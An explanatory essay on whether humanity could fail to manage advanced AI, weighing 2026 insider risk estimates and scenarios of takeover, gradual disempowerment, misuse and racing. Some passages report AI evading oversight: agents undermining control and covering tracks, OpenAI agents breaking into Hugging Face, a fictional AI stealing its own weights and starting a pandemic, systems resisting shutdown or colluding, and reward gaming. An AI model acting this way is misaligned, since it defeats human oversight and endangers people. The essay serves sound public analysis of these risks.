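# Could humanity fail to manage advanced AI? How to judge the claim and how much weight to give catastrophe

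## Stating the claim so that it can be judged

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or another loss from which humanity can never recover. Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work, including planning and research. Mathematicians raised the possibility of such a catastrophe in the 1950s. Many AI researchers now take the risk seriously and many others call it fantasy. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different claims in mind.

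The quarrel reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic on 8 September, after three years there and at its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from very large amounts of text. He wrote on X that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. It would be self-improving if it did the research that makes the next AI more capable, in a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend), publicly backed Coxon. CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* that Hubinger put the chance of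 AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Many commentators treated Hubinger's reply as a blunder or as marketing, although Coxon had left before any of his shares vested, as Mint reported in *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Others objected to the number itself. An explainer from the same week, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, opened with researchers acknowledging a "non-zero chance" of extinction within a decade. That claim is much weaker than Hubinger's, because even a one-in-a-billion chance is non-zero.

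Coxon alone made several claims with different dates, which International Business Times collected in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, and he told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. His post on X was about the end of the decade, and its most famous sentence reported what his colleagues believe could happen, without giving a probability. Hubinger agreed that the risk from current models is low, and Financial Express pointed out in *'AI could kill all humans'* that his 10% was a personal view and not Anthropic's. Replying that today's chatbots cannot kill everybody therefore contradicts neither man. Axios also set Hubinger's figure beside a 25% chance from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but Amodei's figure was for things going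 "really, really badly", which need not mean that anyone dies.

The worry is much older than these companies. In 1951 Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt in time had better be sure they gave it the purpose they really want. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, described in 1965 an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than any person at intellectual work designs a better machine still. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed these remarks into a book-length argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that lists the risk of extinction from AI as a global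 priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The sentence contains no probability, date or mechanism, so someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% could both sign it. By late 2026 people inside the companies had become more specific. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution", and Paul Christiano, a new member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, included numbers and deadlines in his warnings.

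### The outcomes

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens Earth-originating intelligent life with premature extinction, or with the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for a desirable future. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Both definitions require the loss to be permanent, and neither sets a minimum number of deaths. Under Bostrom's wording, human extinction might not count if AI successors went on to flourish. A plainer definition avoids this problem by counting human extinction as an existential catastrophe whatever comes after it, along with any irreversible loss of humanity's prospects.

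Extinction means that no people remain. In an irreversible collapse, civilisation breaks down and the survivors never recover. In permanent disempowerment, people survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose control of their future and never regain it. A very large disaster from which people recover belongs in a separate category. The Black Death killed somewhere between a quarter and a half of Europe's population, and European civilisation recovered. An engineered pandemic that killed a billion people would be among the worst events in history, but would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt.

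Claims about these outcomes need different evidence. Someone who claims AI could cause human extinction has to explain how the harm would reach everyone, including people on remote islands. A claim of permanent disempowerment doesn't require anyone to die, but it does require an explanation of why people would never take back control. Loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, can lead to either outcome or end in recovery.

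Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so anyone's probability of existential catastrophe must be at least as high as their probability of extinction by the same date. The informal term p(doom), a person's probability of an AI catastrophe, obscures the distinction between the two. Axios noted that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

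### One person's numbers

Christiano is a good worked example because he has answered several versions of the question within a few weeks. He helped to invent the training method behind modern chatbots and founded the Alignment Research Center. On 9 September 2026, his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) gave figures for catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. In November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, republished as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a podcast he recorded after the lectures. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) gives another figure from the lectures.

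| Outcome | Deadline | Condition | Christiano's estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible loss of control | 1 year | None | 4% (September) | Christiano |
| Irreversible loss of control | 3 years | None | 15% (September) | Christiano |
| Permanent loss of control | None | Superintelligence without more robust alignment | He expects it; no figure | Christiano |
| AI takeover | 1 year | None | Nearer 10% than 1% (November) | Constantin |
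| AI takeover | 1 year | Developers race without precautions | "Significantly more than" 10% | Constantin |
| AI takeover | None stated | Developers build as fast and as easily as they can | Something like a coin flip | Christiano and Wiblin |
| Death, enslavement or collateral damage that ends normal life | 1 year | None | Maybe 20% (November) | Wilkins |

His September figure rises from 4% to 15% when only the deadline changes, from one year to three. A steady risk of 4% a year would give about 11.5% over three years (1 − 0.96³), so he evidently expects the second and third years to be more dangerous than the first, at roughly 6% each. His figure also rises when the outcome is defined more broadly. In November he gave about 10% for a takeover within a year, and about 20% once he included collateral damage that disrupts ordinary life. The rise from 4% in September to about 10% in November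 probably reflects mostly a change of mind, since the outcomes are similar and the deadline is one year in both cases.

The conditions attached to a claim cause the most confusion. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Mounk in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All* that if anyone builds superintelligence, the most likely outcome is that literally everybody dies. A person who thinks superintelligence is a century away can accept that and still reject Hubinger's 10% within a decade. To get from a conditional claim to an unconditional one, you multiply by the probability of the condition. Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at "maybe" one in three unless the industry slows. If a takeover could happen only through superintelligence, his 10% would imply about a 30% chance that a takeover follows within the year once someone builds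 it. This estimate is rough, because a system finished in month eleven would have little time left before the deadline. *AGI Doom AMA*, a sceptical blog post that gives a low probability to any specific extreme outcome, uses the same distinction when it concedes that doom has become more likely than it seemed decades ago, but only because AI has arrived faster than expected.

A careless report can change a claim's outcome, deadline and condition all at once. Wilkins presented even odds as perhaps the best available for averting a "world-ending" takeover "over the next year or so". Christiano's even odds assumed the fastest possible development, and he expected the real chance of a takeover to be much lower because the industry would not move that fast, as Infobae reported in *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). He had also defined a takeover as a situation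 in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens in the world, and a person who tried to stop them would have as much hope as one person fighting the United States army. This definition leaves open whether people die. He did tell the audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason most of them would die, as Gibbs (2026) quoted him in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. That claim could be true even if the probability of such a death were below one half, as long as it was higher than that of any other single cause.

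### Possible, plausible and probable

An event is possible if nothing known rules it out. Showing that an event is possible takes only a coherent story that contradicts no established fact. Such stories are easy to invent, and a listener learns very little from one.

An event is plausible if a mechanism leads to it and each step of the mechanism has its own support, such as an experiment, an observed case or a close precedent. Christiano offers such support for one step. Developers train AI agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results that score well. He writes that in theory this training could lead agents to undermine human control and cover their tracks, and he takes recent incidents (presumably including the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents) as public evidence that this is more than theory. If he is right, that step has become plausible,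 but later steps, such as AI systems holding on to control against determined governments, need their own evidence.

Strictly, "probable" means more likely than not. Showing that an event is probable requires comparing it with all the alternatives, using past frequencies, forecasters with a good record, or a model that assigns a probability to each step. Soares's claim is this strong, given superintelligence. Hubinger's is weaker, because a chance of more than 10% may still leave extinction much less likely than survival. But an improbable risk can still be intolerable. Axios compared the figure to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

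Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that stating a probability such as 10% implies expertise nobody has, since nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. The people who give these numbers largely concede the point. Hinton, who has said 10% to 20%, calls such estimates "a wild guess". Christiano told his Toronto audience that any figure expresses a subjective opinion, and in his September statement he denied having a model that yields precise or stable estimates. Gold's objection is a good reason not to read 10% as a measurement, but it gives no reason to prefer 0.1%, because anyone who calls 10% far too high is also making an estimate. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, calls any guess at p(doom) a wild one, yet he also judges doom "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust, and that comparison needs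 support just as Hubinger's figure does.

### Priors and likelihood ratios

A prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before considering a new piece of evidence. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence bears on the claim: it is how probable the observation would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false. A ratio of 1 means that the observation should change nobody's mind. To combine the two, write the prior as odds and multiply:

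odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

For example, Christiano thought in September that there was an even chance AI progress would keep accelerating. By November, after AI systems had made what he considered more mathematical progress in a month than in the previous decade, he put the chance at about two in three, though Infobae noted that he called his data low in confidence. His odds went from 1:1 to 2:1, so he treated the new evidence as about twice as likely in a world where acceleration continues as in one where it doesn't. A sceptic who started at 5%, or odds of 1:19, and weighed the same evidence in the same way would move to 2:19, or about 9.5%. The two would still disagree sharply, even though neither had misread the evidence.

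The ratio can also show that evidence is weaker than it feels. If insiders can judge the danger, alarmed resignations should be more common when the danger is real. But large companies will lose some frightened employees even if the danger is not real, so a single resignation such as Coxon's probably has a ratio only modestly above 1. Likewise, the fact that no AI system has yet killed large numbers of people counts for little against Coxon and Hubinger, because both hold that current models cannot cause extinction and therefore expected to see this.

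### What "failing to manage" covers

Managing advanced AI means keeping the ability to correct or stop it for as long as it could do irreparable harm, and preventing people from using it to do such harm. Humanity could fail at this in several ways.

Technical failure means that developers try and fail to build a system that pursues the intended aims. Researchers call the result misalignment. Soares gives one reason to expect it. Engineers can trace a fault in ordinary software to a line of code, but training adjusts vast quantities of numbers inside a modern AI system, and nobody can tell from those numbers why the system behaves as it does.

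People can fail to coordinate even when everyone sees the danger. Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but believed that no one else would act responsibly, so they felt they had to get there first. According to Mint, he also told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, but that he feared what people would do as the pressure grew. Christiano adds that a developer with weak security cannot safely slow down, because an adversary could steal its models or methods and race ahead.

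Misuse does not require misalignment. A system may do exactly what its user wants, and if the user wants a biological weapon, aligning the system more closely with the user's wishes would make it more dangerous.

In the slow surrender of control, people hand over one decision after another because AI makes those decisions better or more cheaply, until they can no longer take them back. This involves neither a rebellious machine nor a malicious user. Christiano expects large parts of AI development to become extremely hard for humans to follow, so that they will have to rely on AI to review other AI, as BetaKit reported in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He also sees risks for anyone who declines to use such systems while rivals use them, which makes the handover hard to refuse. A proof that AI systems have no desires of their own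 would undercut many accounts of technical failure, but it would not affect accounts of misuse or the slow surrender of control.

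## Tracing the routes by which humanity could fail

A failure to manage AI would become an existential catastrophe only through a chain of further events, and evidence for one event does little to support the next. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) draw these chains as sequences of arrows and require a separate argument for each arrow. In most of the chains, a harmful process has to begin, spread, defeat attempts to stop it and leave people with no way to recover. Showing that one necessary step would fail rules out that route but not the others.

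### Takeover by misaligned AI

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out a leading version of this route as six premises, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates before attacking the support for two of them. By 2070, Carlsmith holds:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and agentic, which means roughly that they make plans and act on them.
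2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems of this kind will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. That problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. This loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) give no date and make a stronger claim at almost every step. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they claim that a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would kill everyone on Earth, whoever built it. Kraus (2025) reviews their case in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and finds it vivid but unproven.

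Their argument starts from the claim that AI will not stop improving near the human level. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) cites the board game Go, where within a year AI went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and no human games to learn from, and surpassed every human player in three days. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Developers can also give a system ten times the computing power by connecting more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the size of the human brain.

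But Go has fixed rules, and a program can play it millions of times without hurting anyone. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that self-driving cars improved through a similar feedback loop but needed more than two decades, because developers could expand each round of driving only as fast as safety allowed. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) answers that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. On this view, self-driving cars took two decades because present AI needs so much data, and nothing known prevents future AI from needing less than a person does. The reply weakens the idea that human performance is a natural limit, though it doesn't show that AI will need so little data soon.

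In this story, a very capable system is dangerous only if it pursues goals. Those goals come from training, which strengthens whatever dispositions help the system succeed; developers don't write them down. Yudkowsky and Soares use "want" in a minimal sense. In that sense, the chess program Stockfish wants to win, since it defends its pieces, lays traps and exploits openings. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), asks why an intelligent machine should want anything, given that most technology does its job without desires. Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), answers that developers have a strong commercial reason to build agents, because they can replace paid labour. A language model alone is not much of an agent, but developers already put it inside software that takes an objective from a user, carries out a plan and adjusts to the results.

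Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals are independent, so a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal. Gallow's examples include a superintelligence that wants only to dance the Macarena or to reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron. If the thesis is true, we can't assume that a system intelligent enough to run the world would also be kind. But the thesis doesn't show that a trained system's goals will be bad. As Gallow notes, a system trained for a task seems more likely to want to do that task than to want something picked at random from all possible desires. Anyone arguing that AI could cause a catastrophe must therefore also explain how training could go wrong.

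Small experiments have produced two kinds of error. First, developers may reward the wrong thing. An agent rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Second, a system may learn the wrong goal even when the reward is right. An agent trained to open chests with keys learned to value the keys, and later, when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a similar lesson from evolution, which favoured organisms that survive and reproduce but produced people who crave ice cream.

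Kraus replies that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, check the results and add new tests. Thorstad objects that many of the experiments used very simple systems. He tested GPT-4o, a language model, on a well-known example of a goal taken too literally. He asked it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give tumours to every living human to speed up its research. The model refused and gave the right moral reasons. This shows that the model understood what people mean, which those who believe in the danger can accept. It doesn't show that a system will act on what it understands, and Thorstad himself observes that a system that aimed to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce it.

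His point about degree is harder to answer. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but wouldn't threaten anyone. A takeover requires a system that cares so little about avoiding human disempowerment that some achievable goal matters more to it, and no known experiment comes close to showing this.

Believers use another of Bostrom's theses, instrumental convergence, to explain how an odd goal could become deadly. The thesis is that the same few means are useful for many final goals in many situations. Survival is one, because, as Stuart Russell puts it, a machine can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. Bostrom also lists keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources. Later writers group most of these together as power. On this view, a system whose only goal was to calculate digits of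 π would have reason to gather as many resources as it could and to remove the people who might interfere.

Thorstad separates three claims that the thesis combines: that power is useful for most goals, that agents are likely to pursue it, and that they are likely to pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses power. The argument for a takeover needs the third claim, which does not follow from the other two. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Gallow adds that being a billionaire would help him, but he isn't trying to become one because the attempt would take too much time and might well fail.

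Gallow then tests the thesis with decision theory. He supposes that we know nothing about a superintelligent agent's desires and treats them as a random draw from all possible desires. A means is convergent, in a weak sense, if the agent is more likely to choose it than if it picked at random, which for n options is a probability above 1/n.

A toy case shows how such a bias can arise. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, one of which is being switched off. An agent that accepts shutdown gets that outcome, while one that resists can pick any of the other three. If each outcome is equally likely to be the one it likes best, the agent resists three times out of four, compared with one in two if it chose between accepting and resisting at random. Gallow finds biases towards choices that leave more choices open later, towards leaving less to chance and towards keeping one's present desires,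 but none towards survival, resources or self-improvement as such. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to build up resources first, because that would delay the delivery.

Tarsney, who replies to both critics, also starts from random goals and concludes that the thesis is true but often uninformative. Without knowing what an agent wants, an observer often can't rank its options by power. A laboratory gives more power than a bank account for some purposes and less for others. The thesis becomes more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since it could then achieve almost any goal. In the toy case, if resisting shutdown opened 99 outcomes instead of three, the agent would resist 99 times in 100. So a weak system's indifference to power would be poor evidence about a system that could gain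 that much power.

Other philosophers have also criticized the thesis. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's version needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Goal preservation is the only item on Bostrom's list that Gallow accepts.

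Together, the critics have shown that catastrophe does not follow from instrumental convergence alone. But real systems won't have random goals. Developers reward systems for completing long tasks, and if extra money, access or computing power helps with those tasks, training may directly strengthen the habit of acquiring them, much as a chess program learns to protect its queen. Developers can also penalise the habit. Which influence is stronger depends on training methods, so theorems about random goals can't settle the question.

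A power-seeking system would still have to defeat everyone who tried to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the contest to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. They tell the story of Sable, a fictional AI that steals a copy of itself, runs it where nobody is watching, gains access to biological laboratories, starts a pandemic and improves itself into a superintelligence. Kraus points out that each obstacle in the story is also a place where people could have stopped Sable. For example, its developers do no real safety testing, and the intelligence agencies that detect its cyberattacks blame human hackers. He adds that by the time a superintelligence exists, there could be billions of other capable AI agents, and people could use some of them as guards. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people would not know how to keep those agents on their side either, so the agents might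 collude.

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares are confident mainly because they think humanity gets no second attempt. Developers can safely test an AI that is too weak to kill them, but they think those tests can't show how a stronger one will behave, just as tests on Earth can't show that a spacecraft will survive near Mars. Kraus sees no reason to assume such a sharp divide between weak and strong AI. If capabilities rise in small steps, developers can use each generation to help make the next one safe. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve the alignment problem would itself be too dangerous to trust. That may be true of an AI that solved the whole problem alone, but it is much less obvious for one that helps people with parts of it.

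### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without anyone or anything trying to seize it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they cannot run without them. A firm needs workers, and a government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Laws and elections matter too, but they stay in force partly because people can withhold their labour, taxes and obedience. As AI takes over the work, firms and governments lose less by neglecting people. Some political scientists have made a similar argument about oil states, whose rulers depend little on their citizens' taxes.

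For this to happen, AI must first replace people across most of the economy. Narayanan doubts it will do so quickly. In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk for Persuasion, he used the example of software engineering, where AI adoption has been fastest. AI now writes most of the code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing. He divides such work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it with somebody accountable for the result. He finds that AI has compressed only the building. Mounk replied that existing companies struggle to reorganise, but that new ones designed around AI might need far less human judgment. Evidence about today's companies can't rule out that possibility.

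People must then lose real influence as they delegate. Delegation has begun, often without any institution deciding on it. In 2025, the AI Futures Project cited a survey in which 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. But someone who hires an accountant stays in charge as long as she can read the books and dismiss him. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about societies, which may keep the right to overrule AI systems, the means to replace them and institutions that can revise the whole arrangement.

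Permanence is the hardest part to establish. People have won power back from unresponsive institutions before, through strikes, revolts and the extension of the vote. Kulveit and colleagues make the strong reply that most of these methods worked because somebody needed the people who used them. A strike achieves little in a factory that runs without workers. They also expect losses in one area to speed up losses in another, for example when the owners of an automated economy pay for political influence. But people in a state that still had working elections and controlled its own computing infrastructure would have a way to regain power. A case for permanence must therefore include a reason why every major state would lose both.

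Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risks. As Narayanan and Kapoor quote her, a decisive risk involves an "overt AI takeover pathway", while an accumulative risk builds up gradually through threats such as severe vulnerabilities and the erosion of economic and political structures. Gradual disempowerment is accumulative in this sense, although her account relies more on hostile actors such as cyberattackers. People watching for danger might get no warning of a takeover before it became obvious, but they could see losses accumulate for years without any one of them seeming to justify drastic action.

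### Deliberate misuse

On this route the AI does what its user asks. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists two versions among its paths to disaster. In one, people use AI to cause catastrophic harm through cyberattacks or biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the other, a few people take control of the United States or another democracy.

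An attack requires someone who wants to cause mass harm, an AI that supplies an ability they lack, and a failure of the developer's safeguards. The third condition is easy to believe. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this defence will always be brittle, because harm often depends on context that the model doesn't have. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the user will use it for marketing or phishing.

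Society's other defences must then fail too. In a follow-up essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan note that a biological attacker still has to obtain materials, get access to specialised equipment and acquire practical skills, and that governments can add checks at each stage. In cybersecurity, automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Attackers could freely obtain these tools, but defenders used them too and had better access to the systems under test.

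The same essay admits that slow adoption offers no protection here, because an attacker can use a new tool without first reorganising a company. It also concedes that early internet worms completely upset the balance between attack and defence for a time, and that schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended. Openly downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. The outcome therefore depends on whether defences improve before dangerous abilities spread, and the essay describes the American government's record on this as underwhelming.

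Even a successful attack would usually leave survivors who could rebuild, but a seizure of power might be easier to make permanent. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse an order, and AI that replaced them would remove that check. Rival states with powerful AI of their own could resist, which is a persuasive objection if several countries stay close together in AI, but a much weaker one if one group gains a long lead.

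### Failure to coordinate

A race between developers makes the other routes more likely, because it rewards each developer for taking less care. Suppose two developers are close to building superintelligence, and each can work carefully or race. Finishing first is worth 100 to a developer, finishing second is worth 20, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to both. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one races, that one finishes first. The chance of catastrophe is 5% if both are careful, 20% if one races and 40% if both race.

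If both developers are careful, each expects 0.95 × (½ × 100 + ½ × 20) = 57. If only one races, it expects 0.8 × 100 = 80 and its careful rival expects 0.8 × 20 = 16. If both race, each expects 0.6 × (½ × 100 + ½ × 20) = 36.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 57, B 57 | A 16, B 80 |
| **A races** | A 80, B 16 | A 36, B 36 |

Whatever B does, A does better by racing. A gets 80 instead of 57 if B is careful, and 36 instead of 16 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race, even though both know the odds. They end up worse off than if both had been careful, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 5% to 40%. The table also leaves out everyone else in the world, who would share in the catastrophe without any say.

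These numbers are invented, and the trap depends on them. If finishing second were worth 80, perhaps because a developer trusted its rival to share the benefits, careful work would score higher than racing whether the rival was careful (85.5 against 80) or raced (64 against 54). With the original numbers, a penalty of 25 for racing would also make careful work the better choice in both cases (57 against 55, and 16 against 11). The race argument therefore depends on developers dreading second place and on nobody being able to penalize racing heavily enough to deter it.

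Anthropic is a real example. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version of its safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the terms of the table, the old pledge committed Anthropic to careful work even against a rival who raced, for a payoff of 16. The new policy removes that commitment. The race argument predicts this kind of change, but the case is only suggestive, because a company that had come to think the danger was smaller might have made the same change.

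Narayanan and Kapoor reply that races to cut safety are an old problem with a known solution. Steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants and early aviation all went through such races, which ended when regulation forced companies to bear the cost of their accidents, as the penalty of 25 does in the example. Among developers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its unit. They add that countries have little reason to race each other into unsafe use, because each suffers most from its own accidents. They themselves offer social media as a counterexample, since its harms were hard to trace to a product and regulators moved slowly.

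The essay's remedy also depends on humanity surviving the accidents that teach regulators what to do. An AI that escaped everyone's control would not stay in the country that built it, and no one could regulate it afterwards. The essay explicitly excludes military AI, where governments may have the strongest reasons to race.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, combines a race with a takeover. In the summary by Prospect (2025), AI agents surpass humans at virtually every task within two years, and the United States and China enter an arms race with corporate espionage and a military build-up. Readers then choose between two endings. In one, people ignore the warnings about misalignment and the AI eventually kills most of them. In the other, a mediocre system of control gives humanity enough time to muddle through. The acceleration comes from recursive self-improvement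 inside the AI companies, so it begins before most of the economy has adopted AI.

The scenario shows how the links could fit together, but its detail does not make it more probable. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, has a record that readers can check, because in 2021 he described what 2026 would look like. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, his predictions about the technology were eerily accurate, but those about its effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has conceded. The later chapters of *AI 2027* depend on both kinds of prediction.

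### The case that people keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society about as much as electricity did, and they accept that its capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. But they reject the inference that humans will therefore lose control of it. For that to happen, greater capability would have to give AI systems more power, and that power would have to escape human control. People who fear superintelligence tend to treat the growth of power as unstoppable and put their hopes in alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor have little faith in alignment as the main defence, but they believe people can decide how much power AI systems get.

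One reason is that technology spreads slowly. After researchers invent a method, companies must build products from it, users must learn to work with them, and organisations and laws must adapt. The two authors examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or insurance risk, and found that most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice, which helps explain why organisations are cautious about adopting new tools. The newsletter, under its former name AI Snake Oil, also reported that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. In the two authors' view, self-improvement would not remove these delays, because an AI would still have to satisfy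 regulators and cautious hospitals.

The AI Futures Project objects that the argument from slow diffusion is based on the wrong adopters. It says the most aggressive users set the pace, and in *AI 2027* the ones that matter are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and already use their latest models in their own research. The objection is serious, because a hospital's caution about adopting AI does not slow a company that improves its AI internally.

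The argument then has to rest on control. Narayanan and Kapoor list methods engineers already use: audits before release, monitoring during use, automatic shut-offs, and rules that give a system no more access than its task requires. They also think bad systems will be caught before they are widely adopted. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, but it would do so in an early trial, and its developers would redesign it long before anyone let it make important decisions. They treat deception, where a system behaves well until it has enough power, as an engineering problem that developers can work on by using other AI and examining the system's internals. All this assumes that trials are safe to run, which the July break-in at Hugging Face puts in doubt.

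The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, but doubts they would hold against a far more capable opponent. It compares relying on them to using good passwords against a determined intelligence agency. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that a system becomes such an opponent only if people first give it the power.

They reject a different step in each route. They deny that a misaligned system would gain enough power to take over. They accept much of the gradual route, since they expect AI to worsen inequality, erode trust and concentrate power, but they think such harms are unlikely to become existential. They rely on stronger defences to counter misuse and on regulation to counter a race. These arguments don't depend on AI ceasing to improve, so a new record on a test of ability would not refute them. Evidence that companies or governments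 were giving AI systems broad powers without effective checks would count against them much more directly.

The two camps disagree less about the next few years than their papers' titles suggest. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor (2025) and coauthors from both camps agree that AI will mostly behave like a normal tool until strong artificial general intelligence arrives, if it does. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a future world in which AI is far more advanced than today's, but they say they do not know what comes after it.

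## Testing the last step, from lost control to extinction or collapse

Even if AI systems escaped everyone's control and no one could switch them off, everyone wouldn't necessarily die. More than eight billion people live in places as different as Tokyo and the coast of Greenland. An AI would need the means to kill them all, and either a reason to do it or no reason to spare them. Many people who accept that humanity could lose control doubt that extinction would follow.

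### The RAND study

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, tested that step alone. He published the results with Lathrop and Moon in May 2025 as *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, and summarised them in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team began as sceptics, with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. One convincing scenario would refute it. They ignored whether an AI would try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed. They counted only the death of the whole species as extinction.

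The RAND team examined nuclear war, pathogens and malicious geoengineering (deliberately overheating the planet). An AI might cause a nuclear war if a government gave it a part in launch decisions, if it deceived the people who make them, or if it gained unauthorised access. But even if it launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's report as finding "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war.

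They were less sure about pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The main obstacle to extinction would be reaching the communities that isolated themselves once they saw what was happening. The researchers could neither determine whether this scenario is a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

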